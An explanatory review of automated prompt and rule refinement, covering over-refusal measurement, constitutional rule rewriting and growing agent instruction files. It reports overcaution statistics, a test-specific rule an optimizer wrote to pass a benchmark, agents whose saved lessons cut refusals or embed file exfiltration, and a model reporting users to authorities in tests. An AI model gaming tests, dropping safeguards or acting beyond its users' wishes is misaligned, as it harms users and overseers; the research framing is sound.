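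Dherin and colleagues describe the best readable version as neutral on over-refusal, but its interval is too wide to show that. The data are consistent with over-refusal rates from about 10% to about 28%, and at 28% the optimized text would have added as much over-refusal as the original sentence did. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval comes from five repeated answers to the same 100 harmless requests. It covers randomness in the model's answers and in the AI judge's verdicts, but not the choice of requests.

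Choosing between versions also makes the results less certain. On the requests used for that choice, 65 readable versions improved both rates, but only 31 of them still did so on the test requests. The best readable version's results are therefore good evidence of a small reduction in attacks but very little evidence about over-refusal. The two unreadable versions have clearer results, but a developer who chose one could not review its text.

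### Lessons that weaken refusals

Rewriting can also make a model too compliant. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent fix ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then added these strategies to the agent's context, without changing its weights, and gave it requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

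Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely uncritically on past experience. A note telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and lowered attack success to 13.1%, which undid only part of the damage. Because the comparison was with an agent that had no memories, it can't separate the effect of the advice itself from the effect of adding any long text about getting code to work.

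A single high rating can be enough to teach an agent an unsafe rule. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved well for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It learned that refunds lead to good ratings, and its share of unsafe responses jumped. The online shop could easily end up with the same rule if it refined its prompt on satisfaction scores.

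Some lessons contain the harmful step itself. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, alternated malicious and harmless tasks and let agents save procedures from both. In one example, a user has the agent write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and the agent saves this as the standard set-up. When someone later asks only for the standard set-up, the one they get also sends out private files. Across 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, saved procedures raised success on harmless tasks in 15 and harm on malicious tasks in 17. Deleting the unsafe steps reduced harm in later harmless tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also cut completion of those tasks from 53.3% to 40.7%. Requiring repairs to pass a test on harmless tasks as well brought completion back up to 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%.

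### Harmless requests that look dangerous

The most direct remedy is to include harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the loop, so that the critic reviews bad refusals as well as bad answers. Writing these requests by hand is slow, but *EVOREFUSE* describes a program that generates them. GPT-4o rewrites a harmless request to add alarming context, sensitive words or extreme emotion, then checks that the result is still harmless. The program scores each version by how likely and how confident a refusal is, combines the highest-scoring ones and repeats. The 582 requests in the resulting test set drew 85% more refusals across nine models than the next-best test set.

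This is itself a loop that optimizes against an AI critic. It searches for requests that models refuse and GPT-4o considers harmless, so it can also select harmful requests that GPT-4o misjudges. If a developer used those requests to correct over-refusal, the revised prompt would lead the model to comply with them. People should therefore check at least a sample of the requests before using them to revise the prompt.

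Wu and colleagues also found that models often refuse because they focus on sensitive words and ignore the context. They tested a fix by training model weights, so their results don't show how well the requests would work in prompt refinement.

### Combining the two rates in one score

When the loop includes both kinds of request, the program needs a way to weigh the two errors. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) refines a set of written rules that a model uses to flag harmful conversations. When the rules miss a harmful conversation, the program broadens a rule or writes a new one. When they flag a harmless one, it narrows the rule responsible. One finished rule excludes light-hearted humour that everyone in the conversation is comfortable with. The program also deletes unused rules and merges similar ones.

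The program keeps a change only if the F1 score doesn't fall. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, with *recall*, the share of harmful conversations that the rules flag. Using 100 labelled conversations, the program reduced 23 rules to 6. Precision rose from 73% to 91% and recall from 94% to 96%. On 652 new conversations, precision was 90% and recall 93%. Half of the conversations were harmful, so the share of harmless ones that the rules flagged fell from about 35% at the start to about 10% on the new set.

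A single score can still rise after a bad tradeoff. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. If each refusal in the shop counts as a flag, F1 rises from 160/188 = 0.851 before the new rule to 188/220 = 0.855 after it. The acceptance rule in *Lattice* would therefore keep the change, even though it more than triples over-refusal.

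F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are in the test. If only 1% of real conversations were harmful, 10,000 conversations would produce 93 correct flags and about 1,020 false alarms. Broadhurst and colleagues offer a weighted score for developers who care more about one type of error than the other, but weighting doesn't set a maximum for either error rate.

*MAS-Guard* (2026) adds a 1% limit on false alarms. Within that limit, its optimizer maximises the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs allowed through. The shop's rule would fail on both counts because it lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.84 and its false alarms far exceed the limit.

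### Acceptance rules over several rounds

A rule that compares each version of the instructions only with the previous one can allow performance to decline slowly. If the rule tolerates a 2-point rise in over-refusal per round, ten accepted changes can add 20 points. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which is about training model weights, avoids this by comparing each new model's safety with the current model's, but its helpfulness with the original model's. The same rule would work for prompts.

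The choice of tasks also matters. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) refined safety text for a small Qwen agent without changing its weights. They rejected any change that reduced safety or performance on harmless tasks in the refinement loop's own tests. On an outside benchmark, the refined safety prompt raised refusals of harmful tasks from 29.0% to 48.9%, while the score on harmless tasks stayed steady (83.1 before, 83.9 after). A refined library of written procedures raised refusals to 77.0%, but the score on harmless tasks fell to 77.5 despite the loop's tests.

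*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such a process. Over seven rounds, GPT-5.3-Codex proposed changes to the safety text and keyword rules around Claude Haiku 4.5. To be accepted, a change had to reduce either unsafe behaviour or refusals of harmless requests, without increasing unsafe behaviour at all or refusals by more than 2 points. Automatic checks on wording and format rejected five of the eleven proposals, and the acceptance rule rejected another four.

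Both of the accepted changes were meant to reduce over-refusal. One told the model not to refuse on general legal grounds unless a request involved one of a list of serious harms. Misinformation wasn't on the list, and Haiku began to write persuasive false political posts that it had refused to write without the added text. The acceptance rule missed this because no misinformation request had failed during refinement. The other change opened with "For benchmark tool-use tasks", so the optimizer had written a rule about the test instead of about users.

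With the added text, the refusal rate for new harmless requests fell from 25.2% to 23.4%, while the success rate for new harmful requests rose from 0.0% to 2.7%. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the target model, the success rate for harmful requests rose from 1.3% to 10.7%. None of the overall differences was statistically significant, but the text didn't transfer well.

Khan and colleagues then restricted the permissive clauses to requests that the keyword rules classified as safe, and tested each change on both models. This was still risky, because the keyword rules caught only 4 of 25 harmful tool tasks. Removing or rewording the clauses didn't significantly change the overall rate of unsafe behaviour, but it raised refusals of harmless tool tasks by 4 to 28 points on all four models tested.

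Over-refusal was also hard to measure. A simple program that checked the opening words of each reply for refusals found none from GPT-5.3-Codex without the added text. When an AI judge read the full replies to a later set of requests, the rate was 13.3%. The requests had changed too, but the program was known to miss refusals that politely redirect the user, so the early finding that this model had no over-refusal to fix may have been wrong.

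With the better judge and 290 unused requests, the refined text looked more useful, though again the differences weren't significant. On Haiku, unsafe behaviour fell from 2.8% to 0.5%, with no change in refusals of harmless requests. On GPT-5.3-Codex, unsafe behaviour fell from 2.3% to 1.9% and refusals of harmless requests from 13.3% to 5.3%.

The acceptance rule probably rejected some good changes as well. It rejected one version because Haiku gave three unsafe replies instead of two, but GPT-5.3-Codex later gave no unsafe replies to the unused requests with that version. Loosening the rule would let more real regressions through, so a larger test would be better, but it would need many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-refusal from 20% to 25%, a developer would need about 1,100 harmless requests for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answered the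 same ones.

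## Rewriting constitutional rules until AI judges agree

Two critics enforcing the same written rule may interpret it differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of this disagreement to the rule's wording. In the paper's experiments, a model rewrites a rule until simulated judges agree on who has followed it.

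The rules come from a *constitution*, a list of written principles that a developer uses to train a model. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and the developer trains on the results, so if the model interprets the principles inconsistently, the training will be inconsistent too. He et al. turned Anthropic's 2023 constitution into 56 one-sentence rules and asked five open models whether replies from real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

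One rule requires a response to "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". A pancake recipe does neither, so it fails if a judge applies the rule literally but passes if the judge considers the rule's purpose.

### Measuring disagreement

To simulate a range of reasonable readers, He and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different prompts, each with a strategy from legal interpretation. The "Narrow" prompt requires the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "Broad" prompt asks what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. Each of the twelve simulated judges answers yes or no. If a share *p* of them say yes, the disagreement is the Shannon entropy of their verdicts:

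H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For ten judges who split 5 to 5, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the maximum. For a 9 to 1 split, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so a single dissenter produces almost half the maximum. Unanimous judges score 0. Nine yes votes and one no give the same entropy as one yes and nine no, because entropy doesn't depend on which answer the majority chose.

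### Two ways to rewrite a rule

The first method is a loop like those in earlier sections, with entropy as the score. A small refiner model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the rule and three conversations that split the judges, then writes ten revisions. The program keeps the one with the lowest average entropy on 100 other contested conversations and starts again. It stops when a round lowers the average by less than 0.01, or after ten rounds.

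The second method trains the refiner's weights by reinforcement learning, either on a single rule or on five in turn. Each revision earns

reward = 0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × (1 − edit distance)

where edit distance is the amount of text changed, character by character, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term discourages large rewrites but can't prevent them. When the refiner trains on one rule, every conversation in the set has an entropy of at least 0.9 under the original wording, so leaving the rule alone earns about 0.28 at most. Replacing it with entirely different text that every judge reads the same way earns 0.80. Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning, since adding the word "not" changes only a few characters.

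### Results for five rules

He and colleagues refined the five rules with the highest entropy and tested the revisions on 5,000 new conversations. Seven people also compared each revision with the original rule, scoring it 1 if it mostly kept the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The table shows the revisions that He and colleagues selected, all of which came from the refiner trained on all five rules.

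| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after | Average meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 | 0.43 |
| Privacy, property and similar rights | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Freedom of thought, speech and religion | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 | 0.67 |
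| Overall threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimize | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 | 1.00 |

With twelve judges, a lone dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41 and an even split gives 1. The final entropy of 0.016 for long-term risks therefore means the judges disagreed at all on only 1.6% to 3.9% of conversations, compared with 34% to 81% before.

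The first method did much worse with the human reviewers, and a majority approved its revision for only one rule in five. Its version of the rule on long-term risks required every response to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which almost any judge can check. The refiner's instructions asked it to keep the rule's core intent and avoid wording that suited only particular cases, but the method selected revisions by entropy alone. The refiner trained by reinforcement learning had no instruction to preserve intent, yet it kept the meaning better, probably because its reward included edit distance.

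### Clearer, narrower, stricter or trivial

Rewriting a rule can increase agreement, and so lower entropy, by making the rule clearer, which was the aim. It can also do so by narrowing the rule so that it covers fewer of the intended cases, or by making it so strict that most replies plainly fail or so lenient that nearly all of them pass.

The revised rule on torture makes it clear that a pancake recipe complies, but it is also weaker. The original required replies to oppose cruelty, while the revision only forbids promoting or condoning it. If a user pastes in an approving account of a prisoner's mistreatment and asks for help with the punctuation, a reply that only fixes the commas breaks the original rule but not the revised one. He et al. discuss this difference, although their text swaps the two versions. Most of the 5,000 conversations probably have nothing to do with torture, so the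 average disagreement could fall almost to zero even if the judges still disagreed about the few that do.

It isn't clear whether the two rules about humanity became stricter or more lenient. A recipe doesn't prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks, so the judges may now agree that it fails, or they may agree that the rule doesn't apply and pass it. The first method's rule on torture was clearly stricter, because it ruled out even "describing" torture, which a history lesson has to do. Training on a rule like that could cause over-refusal.

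He and colleagues partly guarded against these problems. Testing on new conversations showed that the agreement didn't depend on the examples used in refinement, and human reviewers could reject a revision that was obviously narrower or stricter. But the reviewers compared two wordings without applying either to a reply, and none of the checks measured whether a rule had become trivial. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match the rulemaker's intent, and they recommend a final human review.

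A test for trivial rules would need replies that should get different verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about judges, since a judge that always gives the same verdict is perfectly consistent. The researchers edited scientific claims and asked seven AI judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after about 94% of edits that preserved the meaning, they changed it after only 32% of edits that should have made a difference. For the rule on torture, a developer could write one reply that challenges an act of cruelty, one that ignores it and one that praises it. The original rule should give the first two replies different verdicts, but the revised rule can't. *PReMISE* (2026) goes further by having an attacker read a rubric and look for answers that pass but violate its purpose.

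### Whose disagreement the refiner removed

Giving one model twelve prompts is a questionable substitute for using twelve readers, as He and colleagues' own data show. The five separate models failed to reach consensus on the rule about equality and discrimination in 94% of conversations, yet that rule was among the most stable of all 56 under the twelve prompts. The rules on torture and on freedom of thought were among the five most contested under the twelve prompts, but the separate models split on them in only 24% and 21% of conversations. The refiner was therefore fixing wording that one model interpreted inconsistently across prompts, which may not be the wording that divides different models.

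The final test used the same model and the same twelve prompts. It rules out sample overfitting, but the revisions could still work only for that judge.

He and colleagues also tried leaving the rules unchanged and telling the five separate models how to interpret them. Under the "Broad" strategy, entropy for a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user fell from 0.59 to 0.40, but for a rule about preferring human control it rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66. This approach can't corrupt the rules' wording, but whoever chooses the strategy still decides what the rule means.

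Even when different models come to agree, they may be no closer to people, who don't share all of their blind spots. Han and Kim's rubric rewriting made judges agree more with each other but brought them no closer to human experts. On news summaries, agreement between five judges from three companies rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Targeting the contested clauses helped, since rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewriting produced no clear gain in agreement, either among the judges or with human experts.

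### Specifications learned from preferences

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) describes a program that writes a prompt from examples of preferred responses. The program gives a model 20 pairs of responses, each with one marked as better, and the model proposes principles that explain the choices. The program then merges similar principles, checks them on other pairs, and ranks them by how often they apply and how often they pick the better response. Another model turns the highest-ranked principles into a prompt of 150 to 300 words.

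A principle is meant to predict which response is preferred, so a trivial one that both responses satisfy is no help. A principle can still be wrong if the 20 choices were biased, and Krishnan and colleagues warn that the prompt would then spread that bias to every output.

They offer two kinds of held-out evidence. In the first, an AI judge counted how many principles each response in a new pair satisfied and predicted that the one with more was better. Its predictions were right 80.6% of the time, averaged over five datasets, compared with 77.3% for the same judge without the principles. The whole gain came from one dataset, on secure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. On the other four, the principles lowered accuracy by about a percentage point on average.

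The second test used new instructions, usually 100 per dataset, and a judge from a different model family. Averaged over seven datasets, the judge preferred responses written with the learned prompt to those of the unprompted model 70% of the time. The prompt also won 75% of comparisons with a version of the model whose weights had been trained on 1,000 pairs. On a dataset of general requests for help, however, the prompt won only 55% of comparisons with the unprompted model, while the trained version won 70%. Twenty pairs from such varied requests probably have too little in common to summarize in one short prompt.

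This is better evidence than a fall in entropy, but it still depends on an AI judge, and no people rated the outputs. When Krishnan and colleagues tested that judge on pairs with known answers, it was right only 60% to 70% of the time.

### The case for and against removing ambiguity

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to agreement as a goal even when the measurement is sound. The five models split in over 85% of conversations on a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". Gur-Arieh and colleagues see this as a sign that reasonable people would also disagree about what benefits humanity. They argue that a unanimous verdict might be worse, because it would look like a consensus that doesn't exist. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) provides some support. Judges given rubrics built on expert knowledge agreed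 more about education and academic work but less in subjective areas.

This objection is strong for questions of value but weaker for the pancake recipe. If two judges disagree about whether the recipe opposes torture, it is because the rule is badly drafted, not because they hold different moral views.

Ambiguity also causes problems. Courts can manage vague laws through precedent and appeals, but He and colleagues point out that AI training has no equivalent. In the blog post *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that a principle favouring responses "less risky for humanity in the long run" could explain why Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities in tests. That is plausible, though He and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a causal link is hard to establish.

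Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They wrote requests that set two values against each other and had AI judges check five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Where the models disagreed most, the judges found a possible violation by all five in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Many of these cases involved principles that contradict each other. The judges agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact rates are uncertain. Using disagreement to find passages that need attention, as Zhang and colleagues do, is safer than letting a program minimise it, because someone still has to decide what the passage should say.

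### Fixed commitments and revisable provisions

Some disagreements will remain however often the rules are redrafted. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose writing these disagreements into the constitutions of national AI models, using Denmark as their example. Commitments based on human rights and democratic values would stay relatively fixed, while working rules would remain open to revision. The public would propose changes to these rules, and a committee of developers and citizens would decide on them.

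Each provision would also be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A *settled* provision has no serious objection. A *contested* provision has a main text and at least one minority text, with a record of who supports each and why. To count as contested, the disagreement must outlast informed discussion, be shared by a group and not just held by individuals, and concern values rather than facts. An *underdetermined* provision deliberately leaves a question open, for example when the laws of two countries conflict. The ban on torture would be settled, and the meaning of humanity's benefit might well be contested. A later committee could adopt a minority text that a program minimising entropy would have discarded.

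Anthropic's 2026 constitution similarly separates a few absolute prohibitions from guidelines that the company expects to change. Beltoft and colleagues criticise it because the company justifies its own values, whereas the 2023 version drew on outside sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also find the 2026 version's parts too closely connected to revise one at a time.

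Their own proposal has so far run only in simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. When developers held half the seats, the process reliably kept at least 90% of adopted provisions harmless until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful ones. But the simulation assumes that every developer acts in good faith. With no developer seats and at least three quarters of citizens acting in bad faith, almost everything adopted was harmful. A fifth of settled provisions, chosen at random, also became permanent, so nobody could later challenge any harmful ones among them.

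## Instruction files that grow with every failure

An instruction can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Coding agents, AI systems that read and edit software on their own, usually begin a session by reading a file of standing instructions. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and many other tools read AGENTS.md. The file might explain how to run the tests, how to name functions or which folders to leave alone. Developers and agents both edit it, often after something goes wrong. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% had changed their rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition.

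Adding an instruction after each failure is a slower version of the refinement loop, with a failed task or a reviewer's complaint in place of the critic's score. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked what happened to such instructions after someone added them.

### Growth, rewrite and regrowth

The data come from 1,867 public GitHub repositories. A program split every version of each file into single instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average, but the median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and about a quarter of the repositories lost instructions. A minority of fast-growing files therefore accounts for most of the average growth. In its latest version, the median file had 39 instructions, and one file in ten had at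 least 131.

Most removed instructions (67.2%) were deleted in wholesale rewrites. Chakrabarti counts a commit (a saved change) as a rewrite if it deletes at least three quarters of a file's instructions.

In 52 files with a long enough history, the first rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%. The file then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite. Because the file was now much smaller, it gained instructions about half as fast as before, although Chakrabarti describes this as faster regrowth. Some additions restated former instructions, and 60% of those restored one that a rewrite had removed.

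These data don't fully support the claim in the study's abstract that prompts grow until agents stop functioning. Of 1,018 commit messages for rewrites, 5% mentioned that the file was too long and none said that it had stopped working.

### Why deleting is harder than adding

If an agent forgets to run the tests, anyone can add a rule to run them. Deleting that rule a year later is riskier, because even if agents now always run the tests, the file doesn't show whether they still need the rule.

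Testing the file without a rule may not show whether the rule is needed, because two rules can prevent the same fault. Removing either one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both brings the fault back. A maintainer could delete one rule at a time, testing after each deletion, but each test is noisy, and some rules concern faults that rarely occur. To be sure of finding the smallest file that works, the maintainer would have to consider every combination of rules, and 39 rules have about 550 billion combinations. Someone who remembers why a rule is there can check that one reason directly.

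Chakrabarti argues that files grow because maintainers forget these reasons, which would make them less willing to delete an instruction as it ages. In the fitted model, the chance that someone deletes an instruction individually starts at about 6% per commit and halves every 3.1 commits. It falls so fast that 74.5% of instructions stay for good unless a rewrite sweeps them away. This gives a simple growth formula:

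permanent instructions = additions per commit × share never deleted × number of commits

Suppose the online shop keeps its chatbot's rules in such a file and adds 5 instructions per commit. After 40 commits, it has added 200 instructions, of which 149 (5 × 0.745 × 40) will never be deleted. About six others are still in the file but will eventually be deleted. Deletions level off at about 1.3 per commit while additions continue at 5, so the file keeps growing even if the shop's requirements never change.

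Maintainers delete new rules more often than old ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if rules were becoming outdated. They may instead be deleting bad rules early, which would leave mostly good ones, and this alternative to forgetting is harder to rule out. Chakrabarti tested a model in which some instructions are more likely to be deleted than others. It fit the data far worse than the forgetting model with one fitting method (−0.48 against 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the two were fairly close with another (0.54 and 0.66).

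Two other findings fit the forgetting account. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did. Files that gave a reason for at least one instruction had 33% fewer rewrites, though only 0.9% of instructions came with a reason. However, people may also feel freer to delete their own instructions, and careful maintainers may both record reasons and need fewer rewrites.

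### Recording the reason

An experiment with AI maintainers gives more direct evidence. Chakrabarti took writing tasks from IFEval and hid their requirements, such as avoiding commas. The target model received a prompt and a vague description of the task. In each round, a program checked the model's answer against two hidden requirements and reported any failure in general terms, for example that the punctuation broke a rule. A copy of the AI maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds could then add or delete instructions in the prompt.

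In one version, the optimizer also attached a comment to each change. The comment recorded the failure behind the change, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would refute that guess, and which guesses had already failed. Later copies of the optimizer could read the comments, but the target model never saw them.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, prompts without comments were 211.3% larger than the original instructions, while prompts with comments were 1.4% larger. Both kinds met 44.0% of the hidden requirements. The original instructions met 85.6%, so although the commented prompts had about the right number of instructions, they often had the wrong ones. The prompts were tiny, averaging 6.6 instructions without comments and 2.2 with them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filled both roles, and each condition had one run per task.

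In a shorter test, free-form notes barely reduced excess size, from 84.1% without comments to 83.6%, while structured comments reduced it to −6.0%. When the optimizer read structured comments from unrelated tasks, its prompts were just as small, but the share of requirements they met was about 5 points lower, so a short prompt alone isn't evidence of good maintenance. Chakrabarti had tried five other designs before this one, so part of its advantage may be due to chance. But it also helped on two other benchmarks, including one made from real user requests, where excess size fell from 38.5% to 14.5%.

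Stronger optimizers added more. The table shows results after 15 rounds on 64 tasks, with Haiku 4.5 as the target model throughout.

| Optimizer | Prompt size without comments (original = 1) | Prompt size with comments | Requirements met without comments | Requirements met with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.68 | 0.97 | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.07 | 1.18 | 38.5% | 41.4% |
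| Claude Opus 5 | 6.72 | 3.21 | 45.3% | 53.6% |

Without comments, Opus 5 wrote prompts four times as large as Haiku's for a gain of about 4 points. Comments helped Opus 5 the most, but its prompts were still more than three times the original size. Better models may therefore make instruction growth worse, and comments only partly fix it.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real instruction files. A model reconstructed the reason for each instruction from the project's history, and a second model used those reasons to prune the file. Two AI judges then checked how well a coding agent followed the instructions that the project's maintainers had kept when they rewrote the file.

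| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the maintainers' rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by AI without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by AI with reconstructed comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with comments beat the maintainers' rewrite by 6.7 points, but beat leaving the file alone by only 2.1. The agent also followed the surviving instructions more often with the original long file than with the short one. This comparison is biased toward the long file, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks on which the agent had followed at least one instruction when using that file. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a shorter file is always better.

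### What extra instructions cost

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions when they have more of them. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, randomly combined up to 20 short instructions, such as using the word "therefore" or formatting the answer as JSON. Three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

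Part of this drop was unavoidable because some instructions contradicted each other, such as one asking for at most 50 words and another for at least 150. The 22 instructions included 15 such pairs, so even a perfect model could have followed only about 82% of a typical set of 20, and the models fell well short of that.

Anand and Chattaraj then had Sonnet 4.6 reorganise each set into a checklist. Sonnet merged overlapping instructions and stated which had priority in a conflict, but removed none. The share of instructions followed rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and by 3.3 points for Gemini, with no significant change for Sonnet. Across nine models, the weaker ones generally gained more. Poor structure therefore seems to affect stronger models less, though they still have difficulty following a large number of instructions.

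*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested short essays with up to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid. Across five models, 59% to 94% of essays met every rule when there were 10 rules, 9% to 31% when there were 40, and at most 2% when there were 80. Having more rules to break explains only part of the decline. Claude Sonnet 5 met all 10 rules in 93.8% of essays. If it had followed each rule just as reliably in longer lists, it would have met all 40 in 0.938⁴ = 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little difference to the final scores.

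In these tests, every rule applies to every answer. A real instruction file also contains rules that don't matter for the current task, such as rules about databases when the agent is changing a button. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied the length of CLAUDE.md from 25 to 500 lines and measured how often the agent followed one simple instruction, to start every function with a particular comment. Over 1,650 sessions, length had no detectable effect, and neither did a contradictory instruction in another file. The number of rules a model must satisfy at once probably matters more than the length of the file.

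Even a harmless file may not be worth its cost. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that instruction files consistently raised the cost and number of steps. Files written by AI slightly lowered the success rate and files written by developers slightly raised it, but neither effect was significant. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex. Most of the agents' failures were in the programming itself, which more information about the repository would not have fixed.

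### Rules that fit the training examples

Growth can also be a sign of overfitting. *SAGE* describes a system of the same name in which AI agents write code to analyse a prompt's errors and then draft rules to fix them. One test task, FiNER, is to label items in financial documents with one of 139 types. The prompt for this task grew to about 12,000 tokens as the agents kept adding rules to tell similar types apart. Prompts from two simpler search methods levelled off at about 3,000 tokens.

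The long prompt had the highest accuracy on the training examples, but it scored 76.5% on test questions, while the shorter ones scored 77.5% and 76.2%. *SAGE* attributes this poor transfer to the added rules. Since the scores came from labelled data, this would be overfitting to the training sample rather than to a critic. The evidence for harm is weak, because the one-point gap between the long prompt and the better of the shorter ones is only about four of the 441 test questions, and the long prompt still beat the starting prompt by almost six points. But the additional 9,000 tokens had no visible benefit on new examples.

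The agent that writes each new prompt has instructions to avoid bloat, but also to "keep all existing rules from the parent prompt intact", and if it obeys the second instruction, it can only add rules. This didn't always lead to long prompts. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the same system produced prompts of about 1,500 tokens, half the length of those from one of the simpler methods. Prompts for FiNER probably grow because its 139 types form 9,591 pairs that a model could confuse, so there is nearly always another distinction to add.

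*SAGE* also refined the prompt of a mental health chatbot over eight rounds, choosing changes by how many real users returned the next day. Seven of the rounds changed the prompt, but only two of those changes had a significant effect individually. The seven measured gains compounded to 29.4%, or 13.2% after correcting for the winner's curse. The prompt as a whole probably brought more users back, but some of its new rules may do nothing, and these results don't show which.

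### When a rewrite destroys useful detail

A model asked to condense a growing instruction file may delete the useful parts. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AppWorld run in which a model rewrote all of an agent's accumulated notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the notes were 122 tokens long and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without any notes.

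Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. They also warn of *brevity bias*, the tendency of many optimizers to favour short, general prompts. In earlier work on generating software tests, repeated optimization kept producing nearly the same instruction, which asked for tests to ensure that the code behaved as expected but omitted details specific to the software.

ACE stores an agent's notes as separate entries, with a count of how often each one helped or misled the agent. A model drafts new entries, and an ordinary program adds them and removes near-duplicates, so a single bad rewrite can't erase everything. On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%.

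These gains depend on reliable feedback. On FiNER, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers to learn from, but only to 71.1% when it didn't. When it updated its notes during the test without the correct answers, accuracy fell to 67.3%. On AppWorld, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had run. An AI critic that misjudges answers could fill a long set of notes with bad advice.

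The case for long notes doesn't carry over directly to rules. Chakrabarti points out that ACE's entries are advice, which a model can ignore when irrelevant, whereas instructions in a file like CLAUDE.md are meant to bind every output. When Chakrabarti adapted ACE to write binding instructions for real user requests, the adapted version's prompts were 95.7% larger than the originals and met 40.9% of the requirements. Prompts with recorded reasons were 14.5% larger and met 47.8%.

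### When a long text is justified

Long instructions are justified when the target model needs the information, can't easily find it elsewhere and uses each part only where it applies. For example, the online shop could reasonably include ten pages of safety warnings for its cleaning products, because any one reply would need only a few lines. Ten rules about tone could do more harm, since every reply would have to satisfy all ten. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* similarly recommends leaving out anything an agent can learn from the code.

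Some tasks need very little instruction. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a number game that a single reusable rule can solve. They also say that HotpotQA often benefits from concise instructions, but a prompt can be too short. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell when Liu and colleagues cut GEPA's prompt to about a quarter of its length.

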